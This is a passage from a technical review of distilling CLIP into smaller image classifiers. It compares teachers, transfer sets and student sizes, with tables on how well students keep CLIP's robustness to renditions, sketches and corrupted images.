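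*CLIP-RD* (Chung, Jang and colleagues, 2026) adds two more relational losses to this approach. The first compares the teacher's image embeddings with the student's, and the teacher's caption embeddings with the student's, and trains the student to follow the teacher equally closely on images and captions. The second compares the teacher's image embeddings with the student's caption embeddings, and the student's image embeddings with the teacher's caption embeddings, and trains these two sets of similarities to agree.

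They justify the new losses by showing that the relational loss in *CLIP-KD* leaves the student some freedom. If R is any rotation, then

(Rv)·(Rc) = v·c

so rotating all the student's image and caption vectors together leaves the relational loss unchanged. The proof is correct, but it doesn't explain why accuracy should improve. A student that uses its own text encoder makes exactly the same zero-shot predictions after such a rotation, because none of its similarities between images and texts change. The full version of *CLIP-KD* also includes feature distillation, which already penalises rotation.

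Chung and colleagues report 57.2% on ImageNet for a ViT-B/16 distilled from a ViT-L/14 trained on 400 million image-text pairs. They report that this is 1.8 points above *CLIP-KD*, which implies a baseline of 55.4%, and that gains under distribution shift reach 2.0 points. But Yang and colleagues had reported 57.5% for *CLIP-KD* with the same teacher, student architecture and training datasets. Chung and colleagues may have rerun *CLIP-KD* under different conditions, for instance with fewer of the web images still available. Their comparison could then be fair, but it would not show that the new losses beat the best published result.

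### Targets compared with inputs

For familiar classes in unfamiliar styles, the choice of target has mattered less than the choice of inputs. RISE's text guidance added 1.0 to 1.3 points to plain distillation. VL2V-ADiP beat plain distillation by up to 3.6 points, but that baseline may have been weak. None of the 15 elaborate losses in *ShiftKD* beat plain distillation on average. By contrast, when Zhou and colleagues kept CLIP's class probabilities as the target and added altered photographs, their student's accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 13.6 points. These figures come from different benchmarks with different room for improvement, so only their rough order is informative.

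A richer target is of limited help when the transfer set lacks the relevant inputs. In the two-weight example, also giving the student the teacher's internal features wouldn't help, because on the transfer inputs any feature computed from x₁ has the same value when computed from x₂.

The target matters more for classes missing from the transfer set. A student can't name these classes at all without some link to CLIP's text vectors, and Li and colleagues' contrastive loss raised accuracy on them from 12.8% to 21.5% with the same images. But new images helped more, as five labelled examples of each new class brought the student trained with the simple label loss to 30.3%, compared with 24.1% for the best losses and descriptions without examples. This comparison gives inputs an advantage, though, because labelled examples of the test classes are an especially helpful kind of input.

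Better targets still helped once the student had those examples. Adding the contrastive and vision-language losses to the label loss gained 8.9 points without the examples and 10.2 points with them. The gains from Zhou and colleagues' altered photographs and from CLIP's probabilities were also almost additive, so there is little reason to expect better images to make the choice of target unimportant.

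## Which teachers pass on robustness, and against which shifts?

Robust image models other than CLIP can also serve as teachers. Some networks trained only on ImageNet are more robust than usual, and several groups have trained other vision-language models on smaller collections of images and text. In comparisons that distill different teachers into the same student, CLIP helps most with drawings and paintings, where it is strongest itself. On noisy, blurred or restyled photographs, other teachers often do as well or better.

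### CLIP and robust ImageNet-trained teachers

Zhou and colleagues compared two CLIP models with three teachers trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet teachers were a ViT-B trained with DAT; a small Discrete ViT, which takes both codebook entries and pixels as input; and a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each photograph. CLIP RN101 has a convolutional image encoder. The table gives results for plain distillation on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

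| Student | Teacher | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1 | 36.1 | 24.1 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B with DAT | 80.0 | 40.9 | 29.4 | 66.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Discrete ViT | 79.3 | 41.7 | 30.0 | 67.4 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 77.8 | 47.0 | 32.3 | 69.0 |
| ResNet-34 | None | 66.5 | 32.4 | 21.0 | 94.5 |
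| ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 with AugMix | 72.6 | 37.9 | 25.6 | 80.2 |
| ResNet-34 | Discrete ViT | 74.2 | 38.2 | 25.4 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-34 | ViT-B with DAT | 74.3 | 37.8 | 25.4 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-34 | CLIP RN101 | 72.4 | 45.4 | 29.8 | 79.8 |
| ResNet-34 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.5 | 41.2 | 28.5 | 77.1 |

The CLIP teachers produced the best students on renditions and sketches. The ResNet-50 distilled from CLIP beat the other two ResNet-50 students by at least five points on renditions, although it was less accurate on ordinary photographs. The students differed much less than their teachers. CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 87.7% on ImageNet-R, 40.4 points more than a ViT-B trained with DAT (47.3%), but their ResNet-50 students were only 6.1 points apart.

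On corrupted images, the students' results follow their ordinary accuracy. The DAT teacher has a much lower mean corruption error than CLIP (44.7 against 60.2), but their ResNet-34 students both had an error of 77.1 and were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs. AugMix was designed partly to help with corruptions, but the student of the AugMix teacher had the highest error of the distilled ResNet-34s and nearly the lowest ordinary accuracy. Plain distillation therefore seems to have reduced these students' corruption errors mainly by making them better classifiers. The evidence is limited to eight students from single runs, but their results on renditions don't follow ordinary accuracy in this way.

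The ResNet-34 student scored 45.4% on renditions with CLIP RN101 as its teacher and 41.2% with the more robust CLIP ViT-L/14, even though it was two points less accurate on ordinary photographs with RN101. RN101 is also a ResNet, which may make it easier for the student to copy.

### Small students and altered images

The order of the two CLIP teachers reversed when the transfer set also included DAD's altered photographs. CLIP ViT-L/14 then gave the better result on renditions for all four students, including the ResNet-34, which reached 46.0% with it and 42.5% with CLIP RN101. But the ResNet-34's accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 63.6%, compared with 66.5% without a teacher. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the capacity gap, a difference in size between teacher and student that can stop the student from fitting the teacher.

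Plain distillation from the same CLIP model had raised the ResNet-34 to 74.5%, so size alone can't explain the drop. The drop appeared only when the student also had to match CLIP on the altered images. Results for the other students show how the drop depends on the student.

| Student of CLIP ViT-L/14 | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet, plain distillation (%) | ImageNet, with altered images (%) | Change on ImageNet-R (points) |
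|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 74.5 | 63.6 | +4.8 |
| ViT-S | 22 | 79.3 | 73.8 | +7.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 77.8 | 75.7 | +4.6 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 78.6 | 79.6 | +13.6 |

Only the largest student gained on both measures, which fits the capacity explanation. But the ResNet-34 lost twice as much ordinary accuracy as the ViT-S, which is about the same size, so the number of parameters isn't the only factor. The ResNet-34 also lost ordinary accuracy when the altered images came from other teachers, from 3.7 points with AugMix to 7.0 with CLIP RN101. Altered images seem to be hard for this student in general, and those made with CLIP ViT-L/14 are the hardest.

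Altered images substantially improved the ResNet-50's accuracy on renditions only when CLIP was the teacher. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 51.6% with CLIP, but went from 40.9% to 40.4% with DAT and from 41.7% to 42.0% with Discrete ViT. This supports the idea that altered images help by revealing more of what the teacher has learned, since a teacher trained only on ImageNet has learned much less about drawings.

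The student's architecture also matters. With altered images, replacing CLIP RN101 with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the teacher raised accuracy on renditions by 16.4 points for the ViT-B and 14.1 for the ViT-S, but by less than 4 for either ResNet. Perhaps students learn more from a teacher with a similar architecture. Addepalli and colleagues draw the same conclusion from experiments in which VL2V-ADiP improved on training with labels by 2.8 points for a ViT-S and 1.5 for a ResNet-50. But in the same experiments DeiT-S, which has essentially the same architecture as ViT-S but a different pretraining recipe, gained only 1.4 points.

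### Inherited weaknesses

Plain distillation from CLIP made the ViT-B worse on corrupted images. Its mean corruption error started below CLIP's 60.2 and ended close to it. Its ordinary accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, too little to explain the change, so the student appears to have picked up some of CLIP's weakness. The other three students started with higher errors than CLIP and improved. A student can evidently gain from a teacher that is mediocre on some shift, provided the student is worse on that shift.

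CLIP also recognises the restyled photographs in Stylized-ImageNet poorly, with 18.5% accuracy. Plain distillation left the ViT-B almost unchanged at 16.2% and raised the other students by 1.3 to 3.7 points, whereas all four gained 9 to 12 points on renditions. Zhou and colleagues point out that CLIP's training data, though varied, are mostly natural images, so the teacher's training covered few synthetic changes either.

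Students don't have to inherit these weaknesses. With altered images, the ViT-B had a mean corruption error of 53.2 and classified 22.4% of Stylized-ImageNet correctly, better than CLIP on both. A student can learn things its teacher didn't from the labels in the loss and from the ordinary augmentation.

Recent evidence suggests the weakness extends to everyday image editing. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four CLIP models and two versions of DINOv2, a model Meta trained on 142 million images without captions. They applied nine common kinds of change, such as JPEG compression, brightness adjustment and blur. The table shows average accuracy on ImageNet for some of them.

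| Change to the image | CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot (%) | DINOv2 ViT-g/14, with a classifier on top (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 86.6 |
| Contrast | 67.3 | 86.4 |
| JPEG compression | 65.1 | 84.6 |
| Frost | 61.4 | 83.6 |
| Defocus blur | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Glass blur | 59.0 | 82.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that all six models generally lack robustness to such changes. That seems fair for glass blur, where CLIP lost about one in seven of its correct answers. It is rather harsh for JPEG compression, where CLIP lost one in twenty, and for contrast.

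They also measured how far editing an image moves its vector, using the radius of the smallest ball that contains the vectors of all the edited versions. The radius is 0 if the vectors are identical and 1 if they are spread evenly in all directions. For JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.084 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.038 for the DINOv2 model of the same size. If the two most distant vectors determine the ball, these radii correspond to angles of about 10 and 4 degrees between them. Under defocus blur, however, DINOv2's vectors moved further than CLIP's.

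The larger CLIP models' vectors generally moved more, so the largest CLIP may not be the best teacher for a student that copies image vectors and will be used on edited photographs. This is only a possibility, because a vector can move without changing the predicted class.

Fine-tuning can make a teacher more stable to compression. Liu and colleagues trained CLIP to give an image and its compressed version similar vectors, while keeping the vectors of unedited images close to those of the original model. Training on 20,000 ImageNet images reduced the effect of compression and left ordinary zero-shot accuracy nearly unchanged. They did not distil the improved model, so it remains untested whether its students would also be more stable.

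### Does the teacher need a huge training set?

Since CLIP's robustness seems to come from its varied training images, teachers trained on less data might pass on less robustness. Addepalli and colleagues tested this by distilling five vision-language models into the same ViT-B/16. The table gives average accuracy under shift on OfficeHome, VLCS, PACS and Terra Incognita. A student trained on labels alone reached 76.0%.

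| Teacher | Training images (millions) | Teacher, zero-shot (%) | Student, plain distillation (%) | Student, VL2V-ADiP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 72.8 | 75.8 | 79.3 |
| BLIP | 129 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| FLAVA | 70 | 67.3 | 76.1 | 78.7 |
| DeCLIP | 15 | 58.2 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| DeFILIP | 15 | 54.9 | 75.8 | 77.1 |

CLIP produced the best student with VL2V-ADiP, but FLAVA's student scored only 0.6 points lower, even though FLAVA was trained on less than a fifth as much data. Average accuracy for this method varied by about 0.4 points between random seeds, so the difference could be due to chance. The two teachers trained on 15 million images, both designed to learn efficiently from little data, did clearly worse. They also divide images into coarser patches than the others (32 pixels wide instead of 16), so their smaller training sets may not be the only reason. The five models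 differ in training method and data source too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of adding more images. The results suggest that 15 million images may be too few and that going beyond 70 million helps little on these benchmarks.

Addepalli and colleagues' method had its largest advantage over plain distillation with BLIP as the teacher (3.8 points, against 3.5 with CLIP), although they say the advantage is largest with CLIP. BLIP came out ahead because plain distillation from it worked unusually badly. Plain distillation never beat training on labels by more than about 0.2 points with any teacher, which strengthens the suspicion that their temperature setting left too little information in the soft labels.

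All five teachers scored below the student trained on labels, yet the student improved when it copied any one teacher's vectors. For example, CLIP classified only 31% of the wildlife photographs in Terra Incognita correctly from the animals' names, but its student reached 55%, compared with 50% for the student trained on labels. CLIP's image vectors contain more information about these animals than its zero-shot predictions use. When Addepalli and colleagues used those vectors to compare each photograph with labelled images from the same camera location, they classified 85% correctly. That figure may be inflated, because wildlife cameras often take several similar pictures in a row. Even so, a student can learn much more from a teacher's vectors than the teacher's zero-shot accuracy suggests.

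### CLIP as a second teacher

If CLIP is strong on drawings and an ImageNet-trained teacher is strong on corruptions, a student might do best with both. Mansourian, Babaei and Kasaei (2025), in *Enriching Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Modal Teacher Fusion*, propose a simple way to combine CLIP with a conventional teacher trained on the student's own task. Their method, RichKD, averages the two sets of logits:

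z = α · z_teacher + (1 − α) · z_CLIP

RichKD uses α = 0.7, which gives the conventional teacher's logits a weight of 0.7 and CLIP's a weight of 0.3. Suppose an image shows a cat, but the conventional teacher's logit for "dog" is 1 higher than its logit for "cat". If CLIP's logit for "cat" is 3 higher than its logit for "dog", the combined logit for "cat" is higher by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2, so CLIP corrects the mistake despite its smaller weight. CLIP's influence therefore depends on the scale of its logits as well as on α. RichKD can combine the two teachers' internal features in the same way.

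On CIFAR-100, the combined teacher made 7.7% fewer confident mistakes than the conventional one. Adding CLIP's logits to plain distillation improved the students in all 14 pairs of networks that Mansourian and colleagues tried, by 0.1 to 2.0 points, about one on average. They also report greater robustness on corrupted versions of CIFAR-100. These corruptions are a synthetic shift, so the result doesn't show whether a student with two teachers keeps CLIP's advantage on drawings.

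Their theoretical argument for averaging depends on the teachers making different errors. If one teacher's score for a class is 2 too high and the other's is 2 too low, an equally weighted average is correct, but if both are 2 too high, the average is also 2 too high.

Averaging can also dilute a teacher's strengths. The closest experiment by Zhou and colleagues uses only one teacher, but it combines two sources of robustness by training the student on both CLIP's altered images and DAT's. For the ViT-B, this raised ordinary accuracy from 79.6% to 81.9% and lowered mean corruption error from 53.2 to 47.5, but accuracy on renditions fell from 65.1% to 53.2%. It is reasonable to expect a similar trade-off from combining CLIP with an ImageNet-trained teacher until someone tests that combination on renditions and sketches.

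### When the teacher is wrong

Engineers often monitor distillation by measuring how closely the student matches its teacher. Hara and Hino (2026) show in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* that this measure can stay exactly the same while the student's error on the real task grows.

A linear example conveys the idea. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + c·x₃, where x₁ and x₃ are independent with mean zero and variance one. The teacher knows nothing of x₃ and outputs x₁. The student has almost learned to copy it and outputs 0.9x₁. Taking half the mean squared difference as the error,

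student's error against the teacher = ½ · 0.1² = 0.005

student's error against the truth = ½ · (0.1² + c²)

If c is 0, both errors are 0.005. If c is 0.5, the error against the teacher is still 0.005, but the error against the truth is 0.13. The student gets no information about x₃, so training it longer or making it larger would not help.

Hara and Hino prove this for small nonlinear networks with random inputs. In their model, the true function depends on a hidden factor that the teacher can't represent. Strengthening this factor doesn't affect the student's training, since the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, but it steadily increases the student's error against the truth. For complex tasks, the increase is roughly proportional to the number of units in the network that defines the truth. In their most complex case, with the strongest missing factor, the student's error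 against the truth differed from its error against the teacher by about 0.27. The error against the teacher ranged from about 0.09 to 0.34 across the networks they tried.

That the student's training doesn't change is true almost by construction, because nothing about the teacher has changed. The useful part is an exact expression for the difference between the two errors. Writing t₀ for the truth, t for the teacher and s for the student, it is

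error(t₀, s) − error(t, s) = error(t₀, t) + E[(t₀ − t)(t − s)]

where E is the average over inputs. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, the last term disappears and the student has exactly the teacher's error. If the student departs from the teacher in the direction of the truth, the last term is negative and the student can be better than its teacher. Hara and Hino's student has no source of information about the missing factor. Students that also train on true labels do, which may be how Zhou and colleagues' ViT-B came to outperform CLIP on Stylized-ImageNet.

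The model contains no images, no CLIP and no distribution shift, so its numbers don't carry over to image classifiers. But the distinction between failing to copy the teacher and copying a poor teacher still applies. On renditions, CLIP is far ahead of its students, so they have a lot to gain from copying it better. On Stylized-ImageNet, the ResNet-50 reached 8.7% by plain distillation, and even a perfect copy of CLIP would get only 18.5%. To do much better than that, the student would need a different teacher or training images with correct labels.

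## Do students distilled on web-scale data keep the teacher's robustness?

Distilling on ImageNet photographs gives a student few examples of how CLIP responds to drawings. Image collections from the web contain drawings, paintings and other kinds of images that ImageNet mostly lacks. If students are less robust than CLIP because they lack these examples, distilling on web images should bring them much closer to its robustness. A large gap should remain if they are too small to reproduce CLIP's behavior.

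*CLIP-KD* distilled small models on 15 million web pairs, but its main teacher was trained on the same pairs. Other projects have used stronger teachers or far more images. Most compare the student with a similarly sized model trained without distillation, which shows whether distillation helped. Few report the teacher's accuracy under distribution shift, which is needed to measure how far the student still falls short of the teacher.

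### A tenth of CLIP's images

In *DIME-FM*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distilled CLIP ViT-L/14 into a ViT-B/32 image encoder that needs about an eighteenth of the teacher's computation per image. They kept the teacher's text encoder and trained the student on 40 million public images, a tenth as many as in CLIP's training set, and 28.4 million sentences that were not paired with the images.

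Because the sentences aren't captions, the loss can't train the student to pick the correct sentence for each image. The main loss, L_vl, instead has the same form as the relational loss in *CLIP-KD*, with these sentences in place of captions.

A second loss, L_pvl, has the same form but uses the teacher's image vectors instead of the sentence vectors, which gives the student more points to compare with. The total loss is 0.7 · L_vl + 0.3 · L_pvl.

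The choice of sentences affects students' accuracy. Sun and colleagues used CLIP to match each image with the closest of 1.58 billion sentences from news, books and other text. In a smaller test with 3 million sentences, students reached 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet with sentences chosen this way, 39.0% with real captions and 33.2% with random sentences.

The table compares the full student with OpenAI's own ViT-B/32, which learned from all 400 million pairs.

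| Test set | CLIP ViT-B/32 (%) | Distilled ViT-B/32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.4 | 66.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 55.9 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3 | 46.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 31.5 | 32.2 |
| ObjectNet | 44.2 | 43.2 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 48.6 | 50.2 |

The student is more accurate on four of the five shifted sets, but it is also 3.1 points better on ImageNet. *MobileCLIP2* (Faghri, Vasu et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 beat its ViT-B/32 by 5.0 points on ImageNet and 7.4 under shift. At that rate, a gain of 3.1 points on ImageNet should bring about 4.6 under shift, but the student gained only 1.6. It therefore probably has slightly less effective robustness than other CLIP models, though this is still a good result with a tenth of the images.

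The student remains far behind its teacher. Zhou and colleagues measured 87.7% on ImageNet-R for CLIP ViT-L/14, about 18 points above this student. Scores from different papers aren't strictly comparable, but differences in procedure are unlikely to explain an 18-point gap. Three papers report scores for CLIP ViT-B/32 there, and they range only from 67.1% to 69.4%.

On ObjectNet, however, the same three papers report scores of 29.9%, 44.2% and 52.6% for CLIP ViT-B/32, perhaps because they crop the photographs or match the classes differently. This 22.7-point spread shifts an average over five test sets by 4.5 points, more than distillation gained in any of these papers. ObjectNet scores, and averages that include them, are therefore only worth comparing within one paper.

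### One teacher, two kinds of transfer set

Zhou and colleagues distilled the same CLIP model into a ViT-B/16, which has about as many parameters as a ViT-B/32. Comparing their students with those of Sun and colleagues gives a rough test of coverage.

| Transfer set | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 78.6 | 51.5 | 16.0 |
| ImageNet photographs and DAD's altered versions | 79.6 | 65.1 | 31.8 |
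| 40 million public images | 66.5 | 69.8 | 32.2 |

The student distilled on public images is 12 points worse than the first student on ordinary photographs but 18 points better on renditions. General accuracy can't explain the gain on renditions, and its coarser patches should have hurt it. But the comparison has other flaws. Sun and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, so their student processed about 4 billion images, surely many more than Zhou and colleagues' students did. Their student also never trained on ImageNet's labels, which may have helped it under distribution shift.

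Sun and colleagues provide cleaner evidence by varying the numbers of images and sentences separately. When they kept the number of sentences fixed, robustness tracked the number of images more closely than it did ImageNet accuracy. Distilling on ImageNet's own photographs raised ImageNet accuracy without reliably raising robustness. When they kept the number of images fixed, adding sentences improved robustness only to the extent that it improved ImageNet accuracy. Fang and colleagues had found much the same for CLIP's original training, where robustness depended on the images and hardly at all on the captions.

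Even with 40 million images, the student did clearly worse than CLIP ViT-B/32 on five of 21 ordinary classification tasks. Sun and colleagues attribute three of these failures (handwritten digits, facial expressions and car models) to a lack of related images, and the other two to the teacher's own poor performance. The transfer set had no images related to the car models, but it had only 90 related to aircraft models, and the student didn't fall clearly behind there. The number of related images therefore predicts the failures only loosely.

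### Starting from a pruned teacher

The teacher in *TinyCLIP* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) was already fairly small. It was a ViT-B/32 from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, trained on the 2 billion image-text pairs of LAION-2B. The transfer set was LAION-400M, with 400 million pairs.

Their loss, affinity mimicking, resembles L_vl but uses real captions, so the student also learns how well each wrong caption fits an image. After one epoch, the student scored 55.5% on ImageNet, compared with 53.4% when trained with CLIP's ordinary loss.

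The other technique, weight inheritance, had a much larger effect. The student starts as a copy of the teacher with parts removed. Each attention head, neuron and feature channel gets a mask that training pushes towards 0 or 1, while a penalty steers the network towards a chosen size. Wu and colleagues delete the parts whose mask is 0, distil what remains, and repeat, removing about a quarter of the original network at each stage. At half the teacher's size, one epoch of distillation gave 54.9% with inherited weights and 37.8% without.

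Pruning lets a smaller student start near its teacher's weights, as Stanton and colleagues' identical student did, but it works well only if the two networks are similar enough. In a test without distillation, students that inherited weights from an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 reached 53.5% after one epoch, while those that inherited from the far larger and more accurate ViT-H/14 reached 41.1%.

In the table, 63M and 45M are the parameters of the student's image encoder. The teacher's has 88 million.

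| Model | ImageNet (%) | V2 (%) | R (%) | Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) | A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 69.4 | 42.3 | 29.9 | 31.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 62.9 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 49.4 | 28.9 | 21.7 |
| TinyCLIP 63M | 63.9 | 55.7 | 74.1 | 50.8 | 31.2 | 22.8 |
| TinyCLIP 45M | 61.4 | 52.6 | 71.5 | 48.8 | 29.1 | 19.8 |

The 63M student beats the OpenCLIP model on all five shifted sets with about three quarters as many parameters. However, the student inherited weights already trained on LAION-2B, while this OpenCLIP model was trained only on LAION-400M. Some of the student's advantage may come from the earlier training on LAION-2B.

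Shrinking the student further lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on ImageNet and by an average of 2.6 under shift, even though the 45M student had trained for 16 more epochs. Faghri and colleagues tested two similar TinyCLIP students alongside what appears to be their teacher. The students trailed it by 3.3 and 5.9 points on ImageNet and by 3.2 and 5.4 under shift. In these tests, smaller models lost about as much accuracy under shift as on ImageNet.

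### The ImageNet-A deficit

TinyCLIP is weakest on ImageNet-A, where the 63M student scores 22.8%, compared with 31.6% for OpenAI's CLIP. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-CID*, found a similar deficit with a different method and a much larger teacher, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14. They removed near-duplicate images from LAION-400M and grouped the remaining 225 million pairs into a million clusters using the teacher's image vectors. In addition to training on the ordinary CLIP loss, the student learns to predict each image's cluster, to match its image vectors to the teacher's caption vectors, and to match its caption vectors to the teacher's image vectors.

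They also trained OpenCLIP models of the same architecture on the same 225 million pairs without distillation and included them in the robustness tests. *DIME-FM* and *TinyCLIP* have such controls for some other students, but not in their robustness tests.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 61.9 | 31.9 | 49.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, 225 million pairs | 62.2 | 21.2 | 48.9 |
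| CLIP-CID ViT-B/32 | 62.7 | 21.9 | 49.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.2 | 49.6 | 58.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, 225 million pairs | 65.6 | 31.4 | 54.4 |
| CLIP-CID ViT-B/16 | 65.8 | 32.9 | 55.5 |

Distillation raised accuracy on every shifted set for both students, so the improvement is probably real, but it averages only about one point. The loss function may be part of the reason the gain is small. Its cluster term puts a weight of 0.999 on predicting the right cluster and 0.001 on matching the teacher's probabilities over all the clusters, so it is close to training on hard labels and loses much of what soft labels usually add.

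The undistilled OpenCLIP models are just as weak on ImageNet-A, so distillation didn't cause the deficit. All the models with the deficit trained on LAION images, and the distilled ones also had LAION-trained teachers. Sun and colleagues' student scored 32.2% without access to OpenAI's images, which suggests that its strength on ImageNet-A came from its teacher's outputs. But its transfer set also included 14 million Flickr photographs from YFCC, and some of ImageNet-A comes from Flickr too, so those photographs may explain the score instead. Distilling OpenAI's CLIP on LAION images alone would separate the two explanations.

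The pattern reverses on sketches, where the LAION-trained models beat OpenAI's. Students distilled from two web-scale teachers with similar ImageNet accuracy can therefore have quite different strengths.

### Students of different sizes on the same data

The most informative test of size comes from MobileCLIP2, a family of models Apple designed for phones. Its two teachers are ViT-L/14 models trained on DFN-2B, a set of 1.9 billion web pairs that another network selected for quality. The students train on the same pairs, using only a KL version of affinity mimicking averaged over both teachers, without the ordinary CLIP loss.

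Running two large teachers on billions of images throughout training would take a lot of compute. *MobileCLIP* (2023) avoided this by storing the targets from an ensemble of CLIP models in advance, and Faghri and colleagues do the same. They also store the settings of each random crop or colour change, so the teacher and student process the same altered image. Sun and colleagues had computed their teacher's vectors once, from unaltered images, and found that strong augmentation harmed the student. This fits the earlier two-weight example, in which the right target for an altered input was the teacher's output for that input.

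The table gives results for students and for two undistilled models trained on DFN-2B. The last column is an average over shifted versions of ImageNet.

| Model | Image encoder (millions of parameters) | ImageNet (%) | Under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileCLIP2-S0 | 11 | 71.5 | 57.6 |
| MobileCLIP2-S2 | 36 | 77.2 | 64.7 |
| ViT-B/16, undistilled | 86 | 76.2 | 62.3 |
| MobileCLIP2-B | 86 | 79.4 | 66.4 |
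| MobileCLIP2-S3 | 125 | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| ViT-L/14, undistilled | 304 | 81.4 | 68.8 |
| MobileCLIP2-L/14 | 304 | 81.9 | 70.2 |

The undistilled ViT-L/14 has the same architecture and training data as the teachers, and may be one of them. Using it as the teacher, MobileCLIP2-B closed

(66.4 − 62.3) / (68.8 − 62.3) = 4.1 / 6.5 ≈ 63%

of the gap under shift, and 62% of the gap on ImageNet. The remaining 2.4 points disappear when the student is as large as its teachers, since MobileCLIP2-L/14 is slightly better than the undistilled ViT-L/14. The images and the loss are the same for both students, so the difference between them must come mainly from the student's size and architecture.

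However, MobileCLIP2-S3 matches the undistilled ViT-L/14 under distribution shift, even though its image encoder has only about 40% as many parameters. A more efficient design and slightly larger input images help it do so. The smallest student, with 11 million parameters, scores 11 points lower.

The students are also about as robust as their ordinary accuracy predicts. On a line through the two undistilled models, accuracy under shift rises by 1.25 points for each point of ImageNet accuracy. The five students in the table lie between 0.1 and 1.2 points above that line. Two models are too few to fix a line precisely, but the table shows no sign that distillation on web images produces students with good ImageNet scores and poor robustness.

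Distillation accounts for only part of the 4.1 points. The students also trained on five machine-written captions per image, while the undistilled ViT-B/16 had none. In a short test on 12.8 million images, these captions alone raised ImageNet accuracy from 49.9% to 54.9%, distillation alone raised it to 59.5%, and the two together raised it to 63.0%. The earlier 63% estimate may also be too high, because it uses a single model in place of the students' two teachers, which together are probably more accurate.

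Better teachers and data have improved ImageNet accuracy more than robustness. The original MobileCLIP-B, distilled from OpenAI's CLIP and a second ViT-L/14 on 1.3 billion pairs, scored 76.8% on ImageNet and 65.6% under distribution shift. MobileCLIP2-B scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but only 0.8 points higher under shift. Faghri and colleagues think their new data favours ImageNet-style classification, which would explain the difference.

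SigLIP 2, another family of image-and-text models from 2025, also has small versions. In the same evaluation, its ViT-B/16 scored 78.5% on ImageNet and 63.9% under shift, while its largest model scored 83.2% and 72.0%. The small model trails by 4.7 points on ImageNet and 8.1 under shift, a steeper loss than among the MobileCLIP2 students. Faghri and colleagues list the scores and training data but not how each SigLIP 2 model was trained, so the comparison can't show what distillation would add.

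### Coverage or capacity?

When students are distilled only on ImageNet photographs, they lose robustness mainly because those images cover too little of what the teacher learned from. Zhou and colleagues' ViT-B trailed CLIP by 36 points on renditions. A student of similar size halved that gap with 40 million images from a broader range, despite being worse on ordinary photographs. Once the transfer set covers roughly what the teacher learned from, the student's small size accounts for most of the remaining gap, which ranges from zero to 11 points across the MobileCLIP2 family.

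Sun and colleagues' student still trails its CLIP teacher by 18 points on renditions, which fits this account. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 trails the same teacher by nearly 19 points even though it trained on all of CLIP's data, so more images alone would probably not improve a ViT-B/32 much further. The share of the gap closed depends heavily on the baseline. The distilled student closed 63% of the gap on renditions when measured from an ImageNet-trained ViT-B at 39.5%, but 4% when measured from OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

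None of the published robustness comparisons isolates both causes.

| System | Undistilled model of similar size | What differs apart from distillation | Teacher's accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIME-FM | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Source and number of images | Not given |
| TinyCLIP | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | Starting weights, exact size | Only as an average, from a later paper |
| CLIP-CID | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 | Very little | Not given |
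| MobileCLIP2 | ViT-B/16 on DFN-2B | Captions, augmentation, small changes in design | Only as an average, for a similar model |

A decisive experiment would distil one teacher into a small student and a teacher-sized one, each on ImageNet and on web images. All four students would train for the same number of steps with the same loss, and undistilled models trained on the same data would serve as baselines. Comparing students of the same size across the two datasets would measure the effect of coverage, and comparing students of different sizes on the same dataset would measure the effect of capacity. The experiment would need separate results for each test set, because an average can hide a deficit like the one on ImageNet-A.
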